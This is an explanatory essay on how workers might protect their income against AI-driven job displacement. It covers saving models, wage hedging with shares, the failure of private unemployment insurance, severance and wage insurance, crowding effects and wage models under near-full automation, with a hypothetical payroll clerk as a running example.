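Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason to save more. In his model, AI replaces all human labour at once on an uncertain date. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns that day:

household's share = (kᵢ/K)^λ ÷ average of (kᵢ/K)^λ across all households

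Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ controls how strongly a household's AI labour depends on its capital. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is higher, it gets more than 10% more.

Households in Maresca's model compete to build up capital before AI arrives. When λ is 1, they start by saving about 80% of the economy's output. When λ is 0, they expect to share equally in the growth, so they spend down their wealth for the first 5 to 12 years. Competition also raises the one-year interest rate from about 3% to between 10% and 16%, depending on the forecast of AI's arrival. A household that lends out its money gives up the chance to buy capital and claim more AI labour, so it demands a high return.

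This saving doesn't benefit the households as a group. They begin with equal wealth and save at the same rate, so none becomes richer than the others, and all of them spend less in the meantime. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off when they all do it.

No real household could use the 80% figure as a target, and Maresca calls his saving rates extreme. The households in his model all expect the same future, face no rent or medical bills that would stop them saving, and believe forecasts from people who follow AI closely. He also assumes the rule that links wealth to AI labour without explaining how it would arise. Governments could tax the owners of AI and distribute the money, which would bring λ closer to 0.

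Even if he is right about the rule, a worker with modest savings could do little to increase the AI labour she receives. Suppose the average household owns $200,000 of capital and the clerk owns $20,000. With λ at 1, she would receive a tenth as much AI labour as the average household. Saving another $20,000 would take her years and raise that to only a fifth. Cash wouldn't help, because only capital counts in this model. She has reason to keep her emergency fund whether or not the theory is right, since she would need the money after an ordinary layoff too.

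### Markets and households so far

Maresca has since shown that transformative AI could lower interest rates instead. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which households differ and AI can automate most labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the return on safe investments falls to nearly zero. Differences between households can lower this return because the gains from growth may go mainly to owners of risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and want to save more.

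Bond markets have moved in the direction of that result. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

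If investors had mainly expected AI to make everyone richer, rates should have risen. They fell, which could mean that people are saving because they fear for their wages, but Andrews and Farboodi point out that investors may instead have expected slower growth in spending or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Investors may also have come to see government debt as safer, if they expected AI to improve public finances. The data can't separate these explanations, and bond prices give little information about what an ordinary household does with its pay.

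Surveys show that workers are more worried about losing their jobs to technology, but not that they are saving more. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that the share of workers concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later.

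More of the workers in that survey expected to save less, the opposite of what the theory of precautionary saving predicts. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* adds that difficulty affording things in 2025 reinforced the effect of AI worries on people's expected saving. One possible explanation is that workers who fear a pay cut want to save more but expect to have less left over. The survey answers are also expectations, and workers may behave differently.

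In a March 2026 survey for the property company Redfin, 36% of American workers were delaying or cancelling a large purchase because of concerns about job security (KIRO 7, *More than 1 in 3 American workers are delaying or canceling*). Putting off a house purchase keeps the deposit available for emergencies, but it doesn't add to savings if the household spends what it would have paid towards the house on higher rent and groceries.

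## Investments and insurance against losing pay

Emergency savings cover months without work, but a displaced worker may earn less for years. To cover that longer loss, she could own assets that gain value when her wages fall, or find an insurer, employer or government that will pay her when that happens.

### When an investment hedges wages

An asset hedges a worker's pay if it tends to rise when her pay falls. Let W be her pay, R the asset's return and h the dollars she invests in it. The variance of her total income, which measures how widely it can swing, is:

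Var(W + hR) = Var(W) + 2h·Cov(W, R) + h²·Var(R)

The covariance, Cov(W, R), is negative if her pay and the asset's return usually move in opposite directions. Only then does buying some of the asset make her income steadier. The steadiest income comes from holding:

h* = −Cov(W, R) ÷ Var(R)

If the asset moves only when the payroll clerk loses her job, she should hold an amount equal to her loss divided by the asset's percentage gain. She would lose about $70,400, so she needs $70,400 of an asset that doubles in that case, $35,200 of one that triples, or $140,800 of one that rises by half.

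Real shares also move for reasons unrelated to her job. Suppose she has a 5% chance of displacement this year, the shares would double if it happened, and their other ups and downs have a standard deviation of 20%. The holding that minimizes the variance in her finances is then only about $38,200. If her chance of displacement is 2%, it falls to $23,200, because a larger holding would add more risk from everyday price moves than it removed from displacement. But variance counts a windfall as heavily as an equal loss, so someone who mainly fears the worst case might reasonably hold more.

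Replacing her whole wage takes far more money. Retirees often withdraw about 4% of their investments a year, and at that rate an income of $50,000 requires $1.25 million. Even if her shares were sure to double, she would need to start with $625,000. The 4% guideline also assumes a retirement of about thirty years, and a 45-year-old may need the money for longer.

Few households could do either. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of American families owned shares, directly or through retirement accounts, and half of those families held no more than about $52,000. So at most 29% of all families had more than about $52,000 in shares, and fewer had $70,400. Fewer than one in five had a net worth of $1.25 million, even counting their homes. If the clerk saved $400 a month, she would need nearly fifteen years to put aside $70,400, ignoring returns.

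### Do AI shares rise when wages fall?

Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, model an economy in which innovation raises total output but takes business from existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Growth firms, which get more of their value from future inventions, suffer less. Their shares therefore offer workers some protection against new technology, and investors accept lower average returns to own them.

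The protection is incomplete because much of the profit goes to companies that don't exist yet, so workers can't buy their shares. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (2008), an early draft, concludes that a large burst of innovation lowers the value of existing firms and the spending of existing workers at the same time, so a fund that owned every listed company would lose value just when workers needed it.

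*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline, and warns that one of its propositions, about blocking AI development, is wrong as written. The part that matters to an investor is a simpler model of share prices, which assumes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's by 25%. The dividends of AI companies rise to 3.2 times their former level, and those of other companies rise by 20%.

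AI shares are therefore a hedge in this model, but other investors want them for the same reason and bid up the price. If the annual chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. For someone with $10,000 to invest, that makes a large difference:

| | Yearly dividend before a singularity | Yearly dividend after |
|---|---|---|
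| AI shares | $377 | $1,208 |
| Other shares | $752 | $902 |

The buyer of AI shares gives up half the income in every ordinary year and ends up with only a third more than the other investor after a singularity. If the annual chance of a singularity is 0.1%, the hedge costs much less, because the two kinds of shares have nearly the same price relative to their dividends.

The two models give different results for broad funds. In Chen's model, the dividends of the whole market rise by 50%, so a broad fund is a hedge. In Gârleanu and colleagues' model, new firms take profits from the old ones and the whole market falls. How a real index fund would do depends largely on whether today's listed companies earn the profits from AI or lose them to newcomers. The fund would buy the newcomers only after they had listed, at a price that already reflected much of their success.

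The price of the hedge also depends on what other investors fear. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that uncertainty about AI raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about 3 percentage points a year. If most investors expect to prosper along with AI, shares pay best when those investors least need the money, so they will buy only at a discount. A clerk who expects to lose from AI could then buy her hedge cheaply, but she would pay extra if most investors shared her fear, as in Chen's model.

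### How the hedge could fail

The profits could go to owners of private companies. Chen's model depends on this, since households could hedge almost completely if they could buy founders' stakes and other private AI shares. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2021) argue in *Left Behind* that shareholders don't capture all the gains from innovation in general, even when they own the innovating firm, because part goes to the innovators themselves. The problem may shrink as AI companies list their shares, although a worker who buys on the first day of trading has missed all the earlier growth. When SpaceX filed for a record stock market listing, Economist Writing Every Day's *Bubble Worries Mean Diversify…. But How?* expected OpenAI and Anthropic to follow with record-breaking listings of their own.

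Customers could also get most of the benefit. If several companies sell equally good payroll agents, competition may push the price down close to the cost of running them. The clerk would still lose her job, but the savings would go to the furniture makers and hospitals that no longer need her. A broad fund would own shares in some of those customers, unlike a fund that held only AI companies.

A crash could come at the same time as the layoffs. According to Wachter and Wachter, five American technology companies spent $381 billion on capital investment in 2025 and will spend about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

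Estimates of how much AI companies need to earn vary widely. *After the AI Crash* (2026) cites J.P. Morgan's estimate of $650 billion a year in revenue and the consultancy Bain's estimate of $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $17 billion in 2025. Anthropic alone took in as much in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an operating loss, according to Fortune's November report *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

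A fall in share prices wouldn't necessarily cause a recession. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, calculates that if shareholders lost $10 trillion, they would cut their spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP, which an otherwise healthy economy could probably withstand. But AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the year to the end of 2025, and companies might cut that investment too. Employers tend to save automation layoffs for downturns, so in a recession the clerk could lose her job to existing software while shares in the company that made it were falling.

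Finally, governments could tax the gains. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called for robot taxes in April 2026. A tax that funded help for displaced workers would make the hedge less necessary. In Chen's example of an extreme singularity, the economy's total consumption rises tenfold while the typical household's halves. A 30% tax on AI owners would instead raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. In the model, such transfers also lower the price of AI shares because households need them less.

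### Index funds, AI shares and employer shares

The clerk can lose her job in several ways, and each investment protects her against only some of them. The table shows what might happen to $20,000 in each investment. She is displaced in every column, and the returns are hypothetical.

| $20,000 invested in | AI succeeds and replaces payroll clerks | AI shares crash and a recession follows | A rival ruins her employer |
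|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index fund | +$8,000 | −$7,000 | +$1,000 |
| AI shares | +$30,000 | −$14,000 | +$1,000 |
| Employer's shares | +$2,000 | −$8,000 | −$16,000 |

AI shares gain most in the scenario a worker probably buys them for, and lose most in a crash. A broad fund reduces both the gains and the losses. She may also own more AI shares than she thinks. According to Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026), a few technology and AI companies have driven much of the recent rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. AI therefore affects both her portfolio and her future wages, though the two risks may partly offset each other.

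Employer shares are usually the worst hedge because a worker can lose both her job and her savings to the same bad news. *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) finds that when competing firms innovate, workers tend to earn less and face a greater risk of large income losses. A worker could hedge against this by buying shares in her employer's competitors. When her own employer innovates, her earnings tend to grow slightly faster but less predictably.

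Even employees of AI companies face this problem. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a young employee whose salary, bonus, career and shares all depend on the same market. Some AI company employees have made twenty times their money on paper and, given an opportunity to sell, could pay off a house or buy other investments. A worker paid partly in shares can do the same on a smaller scale, after checking the tax and any rules on when she may sell. If her employer offers shares at a discount, she can buy them and then sell them.

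Government bonds are a less obvious hedge, but existing bonds have gained value around major AI releases because long-term interest rates fell. If rates fall by 0.1 percentage points, a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years gains about 2%, or $400 on a $20,000 holding, which is far too little to replace lost pay. Andrews and Farboodi mention later research that found rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. If faster growth pushed interest rates after inflation from 3% to 31%, as in Chow and colleagues' example, the same twenty-year bond would lose about 99% of its value, even if it were protected against inflation.

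For a clerk with modest savings, a low-cost broad fund is the most sensible long-term investment of these, once she has set aside emergency cash. She could add a small holding of AI shares if she could afford to lose it. Neither is likely to cover her lost pay. If she held $20,000 in shares and they doubled, the gain would cover 28% of it.

### Why almost nobody sells unemployment insurance

Very few companies sell insurance against losing a job. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, argues that this is because workers know too much about their own risk. A clerk may have heard that her employer is testing an AI agent for payroll, while an insurer knows only her age, occupation, pay and time in the job.

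Hendren tested this with a survey that asked Americans over 50 how likely they were to lose their job in the next twelve months. Their answers helped predict who would lose a job, even after he adjusted for industry, occupation, pay, tenure and other facts an insurer could use to set prices. Families also acted on what they knew. When workers learned their job was at risk, their spouses were more likely to start working, and households spent 2.7% less on food one to two years before unemployment, even though their income hadn't yet dropped.

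Workers' knowledge of their own risk can destroy the insurance market through adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Suppose 100 clerks can buy a policy that pays $10,000 if they lose their jobs. Ninety have a 2% chance of losing their jobs, five have a 10% chance and five have a 30% chance. Each clerk knows her own risk, but the insurer can't tell them apart.

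If everyone buys, the average risk is 3.8% and the insurer has to charge at least $380 to break even. The safest clerks would get back only $200 on average. Even if they would pay 60% more than that for peace of mind, their limit is $320, so they don't buy. The average risk of the other ten is 20%, which raises the price to $2,000. The clerks with a 10% risk would pay at most $1,600, so they leave too. The insurer then has to charge the remaining five $3,000 each. If some of those five know that they are in more danger than the rest, the same thing can happen again.

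Hendren estimates that moderately risk-averse workers would pay a 60% markup for insurance. To make a profit, an insurer would need customers willing to pay a markup of at least 70%, and his best estimates of the markup needed are above 300%. He concludes that no price would make the business profitable.

Two American companies tried to sell such insurance anyway. PayCheck Guardian began selling policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, when industry consultants said that customers knew their situation better than an insurer could. IncomeAssure later sold policies in some occupations and industries that topped up state benefits to half of a worker's former pay. By Hendren's rough calculation, it charged more than six times what it could expect to pay out. For the payroll clerk, whose state benefits would already replace about 46% of her pay, such a policy would add about $180 a month if she lost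 her job, or about $1,100 over six months. At a 2% risk of job loss, the expected payout is about $22. At IncomeAssure's markup, the policy would cost her more than $130.

AI adds a second difficulty for insurers because it can raise many workers' risk of losing pay at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 clerks, each with an independent 2% risk, can expect close to 200 claims a year. If a new AI payroll agent raises everyone's risk to 20%, the insurer can expect about 2,000. Signing up more clerks wouldn't help, because they would all face the same threat.

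### What a worker can arrange today

**Severance pay** is the closest thing to insurance that many American workers can get, but federal law doesn't require employers to offer it. A clerk whose employer pays two weeks' wages for each year of service would receive 24 weeks' pay after twelve years, or about $23,100, which is almost a third of her expected loss. She usually loses this protection when she changes employer, because her years of service restart from zero. She can ask the new employer for a guaranteed minimum before she accepts the job, when she has the most bargaining power. Severance is worth less at a failing company, which may not have the money to pay it.

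**Notice** gives the clerk more months of wages and time to look for work while she is still employed. The American WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. It usually applies only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, so the Act would not require an employer to give notice before replacing a three-person payroll department. In Denmark, a salaried employee with twelve years' service is entitled to six months' notice and one month's severance pay. On the clerk's salary, that comes to about $29,000 before she claims any benefits.

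**Union agreements** can cover job losses caused by technology. The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with large Las Vegas casino companies provide $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates a worker's job. A worker can't get such an agreement alone, but she can join a union, or help to organise one, before her employer chooses its software. If a contract covers only jobs that technology eliminates, an employer might avoid paying severance by saying that it cut the job because sales were falling.

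**Income-protection policies** often don't protect against layoffs. In the United States, they are usually disability insurance, which pays when illness or injury prevents someone from working. Some lenders sell cover that makes loan payments after an involuntary job loss, usually for a limited number of months. These policies commonly exclude people who resign, are dismissed for misconduct, or knew about coming layoffs when they bought the policy. Many also refuse claims in the first few months. These exclusions protect the insurer from the customers Hendren describes, so a clerk who buys a policy after a layoff is announced usually won't be covered for it.

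One way to avoid adverse selection is to include income insurance in union membership fees, as many Swedish unions do. The insurance tops up state unemployment benefits for members who earn more than the benefits cover. Low-risk members pay for it along with everyone else, so the insurer doesn't cover only people who expect to lose their jobs. New members usually have to wait before they can claim.

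### Protection that needs a law

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. The United States has offered it to some workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half of the drop in their pay, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. The payroll clerk would not have qualified, because she was 45 and lost her job to software rather than foreign trade. If she had qualified and her pay had fallen from $50,000 to $40,000, she would have received $5,000 a year for two years. The present value of those payments is about $9,600, or 14% of her ten-year loss.

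*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit to measure the effect of the payments, comparing people who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with people who were slightly too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The researchers estimate that the programme paid for itself.

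Selection is a much smaller problem in this study than in most studies of help for displaced workers, since people can't choose their age. The result also makes economic sense, because wage insurance starts when someone finds work and their unemployment benefits stop, which gives them a reason to accept a lower-paid job quickly. But the study covers workers near 50 who could still find an employer. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, and it ends after two years even if their pay never recovers.

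The trade programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, but the idea doesn't have to be limited to trade. In 2001, Kletzer and Litan proposed a broader version that would have paid displaced workers half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after they lost their jobs. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published in October 2026, sets out a costed plan to protect workers from disruption by AI. Workers can't sign up for it because it is a policy proposal.

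*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that American unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also give displaced workers a reason to join a union. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes that governments help households build up investments, especially those that own little now. For countries where people already save a lot, it suggests letting workers withdraw part of their long-term savings early, perhaps a third, if the government declares a long period of high unemployment. Someone with $60,000 in such an account could take out $20,000 but would have that much less for retirement.

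## What would still work if most occupations were hit at once

The hedges that helped workers in the past relied on conditions that the shock had not changed. High earners recovered from the China shock because employers outside manufacturing were still hiring, and Norwegians who moved after losing a job did best in the largest labour markets. A worker can judge whether a hedge would survive broad displacement by asking whether the condition it relied on would still hold.

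Switching occupations works only if other occupations are hiring, and moving works only if the shock has spared some places. Retraining pays off only if the new skill stays valuable until the course has paid for itself, which took about six years in the payroll clerk's $21,000 example. A credential has to stay scarce or be required by law, and someone still has to want the work. Cash helps if it lasts until income resumes. Shares help only if the profits from AI reach companies that ordinary people can own, and governments keep enforcing their ownership.

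When AI displaces workers in only some occupations, most of these conditions still hold somewhere. Broad displacement threatens several of them at once, partly because AI affects so many occupations and partly because many people would be seeking the same alternatives.

### When everyone takes the same step

A step that helps one worker can fail when millions take it. Overlooking this is called the fallacy of composition. The payroll clerk improves her own chances by sending out twice as many applications, but if every displaced clerk does the same, employers receive twice as many for the same vacancies and may not hire anyone extra.

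*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured this kind of crowding in a French experiment, in which private agencies gave unemployed young graduates intensive help with finding work. An ordinary trial would have compared graduates offered help with others in the same town, and the programme would have looked successful even if the helped graduates had simply taken jobs from the others.

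The researchers therefore randomised twice. They first drew lots to set the share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets who would get an offer: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then drew lots within each market to choose the people. This let them compare graduates who got no offer with similar graduates in markets where nobody got one.

After eight months, graduates offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who were not. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas outside the programme. The net gain was about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The research network J-PAL reports that the loss to graduates not offered the programme reached 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets. After twelve months, the gains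 to those offered it had disappeared.

The 2.1-point loss is only weakly significant. If crowding caused it, the loss should have grown as more graduates got help, but the researchers couldn't show that it did. Earlier results are also mixed. One study found no such losses from a British programme for young unemployed people, while a Danish trial found hints of large ones. But the French losses were clearest where jobs were scarce, and broad displacement would make jobs scarce in most places.

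Crowding can also lower the pay in an occupation that people retrain for. Suppose that 10,000 people in a region work in a trade that pays $52,000, and that displaced clerks who don't retrain can earn $40,000. As clerks enter the trade, its pay falls:

pay = $52,000 × (10,000 ÷ total workers)^(1/1.5)

The 1.5 means that employers hire about 1.5% more workers when pay falls by 1%. The last column ignores interest:

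| Clerks who enter the trade | Pay in the trade | Yearly gain over a $40,000 job | Years to recover $21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52,000 | $12,000 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | $48,800 | $8,800 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | $46,050 | $6,050 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | $39,680 | −$320 | Never |

Looking only at today's pay, each of the 5,000 clerks would expect to gain $12,000 a year. The people already in the trade would each lose about $12,300 a year. If a licence with few training places kept newcomers out, pay would hold up, but most of the clerks would never get in.

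America's 161,100 payroll clerks could move into many different trades without changing pay much. But the millions of other workers whom Manning and Aguirre rate as highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt might consider the same trades. A payroll clerk therefore has a reason to prefer an occupation that few of her colleagues are choosing.

The number of jobs isn't fixed, however. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems costing 70% of a human wage compete with 300 people for positions at 25 firms. Unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points when firms couldn't add positions, but by only 4.1 points when they could, because cheap AI made it profitable to expand. That smaller rise ranged from 7.2 points with the least price-sensitive customers tested to almost zero with the most price-sensitive. The simulation doesn't describe any real economy,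 and even its least price-sensitive customers respond to price much more than a firm buying payslips would.

Mass layoffs can also reduce spending on what the remaining workers produce. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might lay workers off anyway. With the paper's illustrative values, AI can replace a $50,000 worker for $15,000, which saves her employer $35,000. She recovers 30% of her lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, her employer bears only $1,750 of that loss. Each firm therefore cuts more jobs than would be best for the industry's profits.

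This theory probably overstates the fall in spending, because its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their gains in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains even if owners spend some of their gains there, workers are retrained, or workers are given shares. A displaced clerk could end up applying to shops and restaurants just as they are losing customers.

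### Why speed matters

The same amount of automation can do more harm if it arrives quickly. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two transitions that both end with AI doing 35% of the work people do now. AI adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. AI displaces another 31.5% of the workforce in both, but the peak rate is 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slow transition and 8.75% in the fast one.

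Displaced workers need training places, instructors and advisers, and the economy can help only so many people back into work at a time. If U people are waiting and the system can handle at most Z people a year, the number who return to work each year is:

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

When the queue is very short, a worker gets through in about nine and a half months on average. She would need about 17 months if the queue stayed at one year's capacity, and about three years if it stayed at three years' capacity. If the payroll clerk kept to her usual spending, a three-year wait would cost her $111,000 after unemployment benefits, about three times her larger emergency fund.

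As waits lengthen and pay falls in the jobs displaced workers are moving into, more of them give up and live on disability benefits or an early pension. In Levy Yeyati's main case, which sets capacity equal to the slow transition's peak, 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good in the slow transition and 26.0% in the fast one. With half that capacity, the figures are 24.4% and 45.3%.

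Each displaced worker also lengthens the wait for the others. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the others in the queue a combined 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. A clerk who expects a fast transition therefore has a reason to retrain before the queue forms, which would also shorten the wait for others.

The 8.0% and 26.0% aren't forecasts. Levy Yeyati adjusted the model so that its slow transition matched an exit rate of about 8%, which he calculated from a January 2024 government survey of 1,425 displaced workers. A single survey can't show whether those people had left work for good. The nine-and-a-half-month figure comes from people in federal training programmes, who may not be typical. He set how readily people give up on work using evidence from extended unemployment benefits in 2007–11, and assumed that a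 quarter of the effect was lasting.

The 35% and the limits on capacity are scenarios, not estimates. The model also optimistically assumes that AI doesn't directly reduce demand for labour in the jobs displaced workers move into, though it probably would if displacement were broad.

### Wages as automation nears completion

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines learn to do tasks in order of complexity, while people can do all of them. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. K is the amount of capital, such as computers and robots, and L is the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. People earn more than machines as long as:

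K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that, there are too few tasks that only people can do, so some people have to compete with machines, and a person earns no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work.

The table applies their equations to this case. It assumes that tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), and sets output and wages without automation to 1:

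| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do while machines do more of everything else. Once automation passes about 70%, too many people share the remaining tasks for wages to keep rising. Decades of rising wages are therefore weak evidence that further automation will keep raising them. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would still raise average wages today while reducing labour's share of income, although pay could fall in some sectors.

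The table keeps the amount of capital fixed, but in practice firms would build more machines, which makes people scarcer and raises their wages. Wages then depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative settings, wages keep growing if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and collapse if it shrinks faster. They grow by about 2% if the share shrinks by 1% a year, and by 18% if it shrinks by 9%.

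Wages keep growing only if some tasks always remain for people, regardless of how much is saved and invested. In a simulation where machines can do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the twenty years are over. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but can't do a long tail of others. Wages collapse, then start recovering around the ninth year, once firms have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. Savings could in principle support a worker until the recovery, but few households could live on them for that long.

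Wages could also recover if AI speeds up research enough to make people more productive along with machines. Scarce land, minerals or energy would hurt wages, because they limit how many machines firms can build. When Korinek and Suh add such a fixed resource to their model, wages eventually fall to the return on machines, even if machines can never do some tasks.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) values a worker by the computing power needed to replace her. If computers could do a clerk's work for $30,000 a year, no employer would pay the clerk more than that, however rich the economy became. In this model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, though people may still work alongside it. Some less essential work, such as hospitality or live performance, may stay entirely human, but only because it pays too little to justify using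 computers for it. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Yet Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as people used to, and earn more. This argument fails if the AI economy has made the land or energy those workers need too expensive. It also doesn't guarantee any individual worker's wages. If two people earn $50,000 each, and later one earns $30,000 and the other $90,000, total wages have risen by a fifth.

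His baseline is an economy in which computers do no work. Present wages already reflect decades of automation, so they could fall a long way without contradicting his result. In the table above, the wage drops from 4.7 to 1.0 and is still no lower than it was without automation.

How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If AI can do a task but computing power is scarce, wages adjust gradually, and the clerk can reconsider her choices each year. If computing power is plentiful, her pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that required her skills.

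Even if average pay in the remaining jobs stays high, there may be few of those jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows how total labour income can collapse while the people still working earn as much as before, or more. The remaining jobs may also be automated before long, because the people doing them produce data that AI can learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which, if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more effort goes into the work that AI has learned the least about. That work produces the data AI needs to take it over, and wages stagnate in the long run.

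### Work that might stay human

**Physical work** is an obvious refuge from AI that writes and calculates. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a lot of computation. Robots have done best in places that companies can map or control. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and Amazon had put about a million robots into its warehouses by mid-2025. Homes are harder for robots. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have people remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

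A plumber who works under a different sink every day looks safer than a driver or a warehouse worker, but it is hard to say for how long. The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, and Korinek and Suh expect similar advances to affect skilled manual work too. Manufacturers would still have to build, sell and maintain the robots, which takes longer than releasing software. An electrician's training could plausibly pay for itself before robots compete with her, but it may not protect a 45-year-old until she retires.

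**A preference for people** could preserve jobs that machines can do. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of what customers pay for. In one experiment reported by Fortune (2026), people were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical good after learning that some others wouldn't be allowed to buy it. In a follow-up, that premium fell sharply if AI had helped make the product. This suggests that some people will pay for exclusive, handmade things, but families choosing a care home have other priorities, so the finding may not apply to care work.

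Surveys suggest that some resistance to AI would last. Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automating about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* The study's abstract, in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes objections to AI's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections on principle, which persist.

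But people who object to AI in a survey may still choose it when it costs less or works better. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". The 58% is also a share of occupations, not jobs, so these objections could protect far more or far less than 42% of workers.

**Care work** may last longer than most work because it combines physical help with company that many people would rather get from a person. But it would attract many displaced workers, which would hold down pay. Its customers would also need incomes of their own or a government that pays for their care.

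**Legal responsibility** keeps some work human even when machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call work that a society might reserve for people, such as judging or lawmaking, "nostalgic jobs". With enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after machines can do everything. But reserving work for people sacrifices more output over time. When Korinek and Suh slow automation to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had. People might also stop insisting on human judges if AI proved clearly fairer.

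A legal duty may protect only a few jobs in each workplace. An employer may want a named person to be responsible for its tax filings, but one payroll manager can sign off on work that once took thirty clerks.

### Income from ownership

Under near-complete automation, most income would go to the owners of machines, which makes shares more valuable as a hedge. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns while it is scarce, then the same returns as other capital once companies have built enough of it. The makers of AI chips may therefore not always be the best investment, and a broad fund depends less on when those returns fall.

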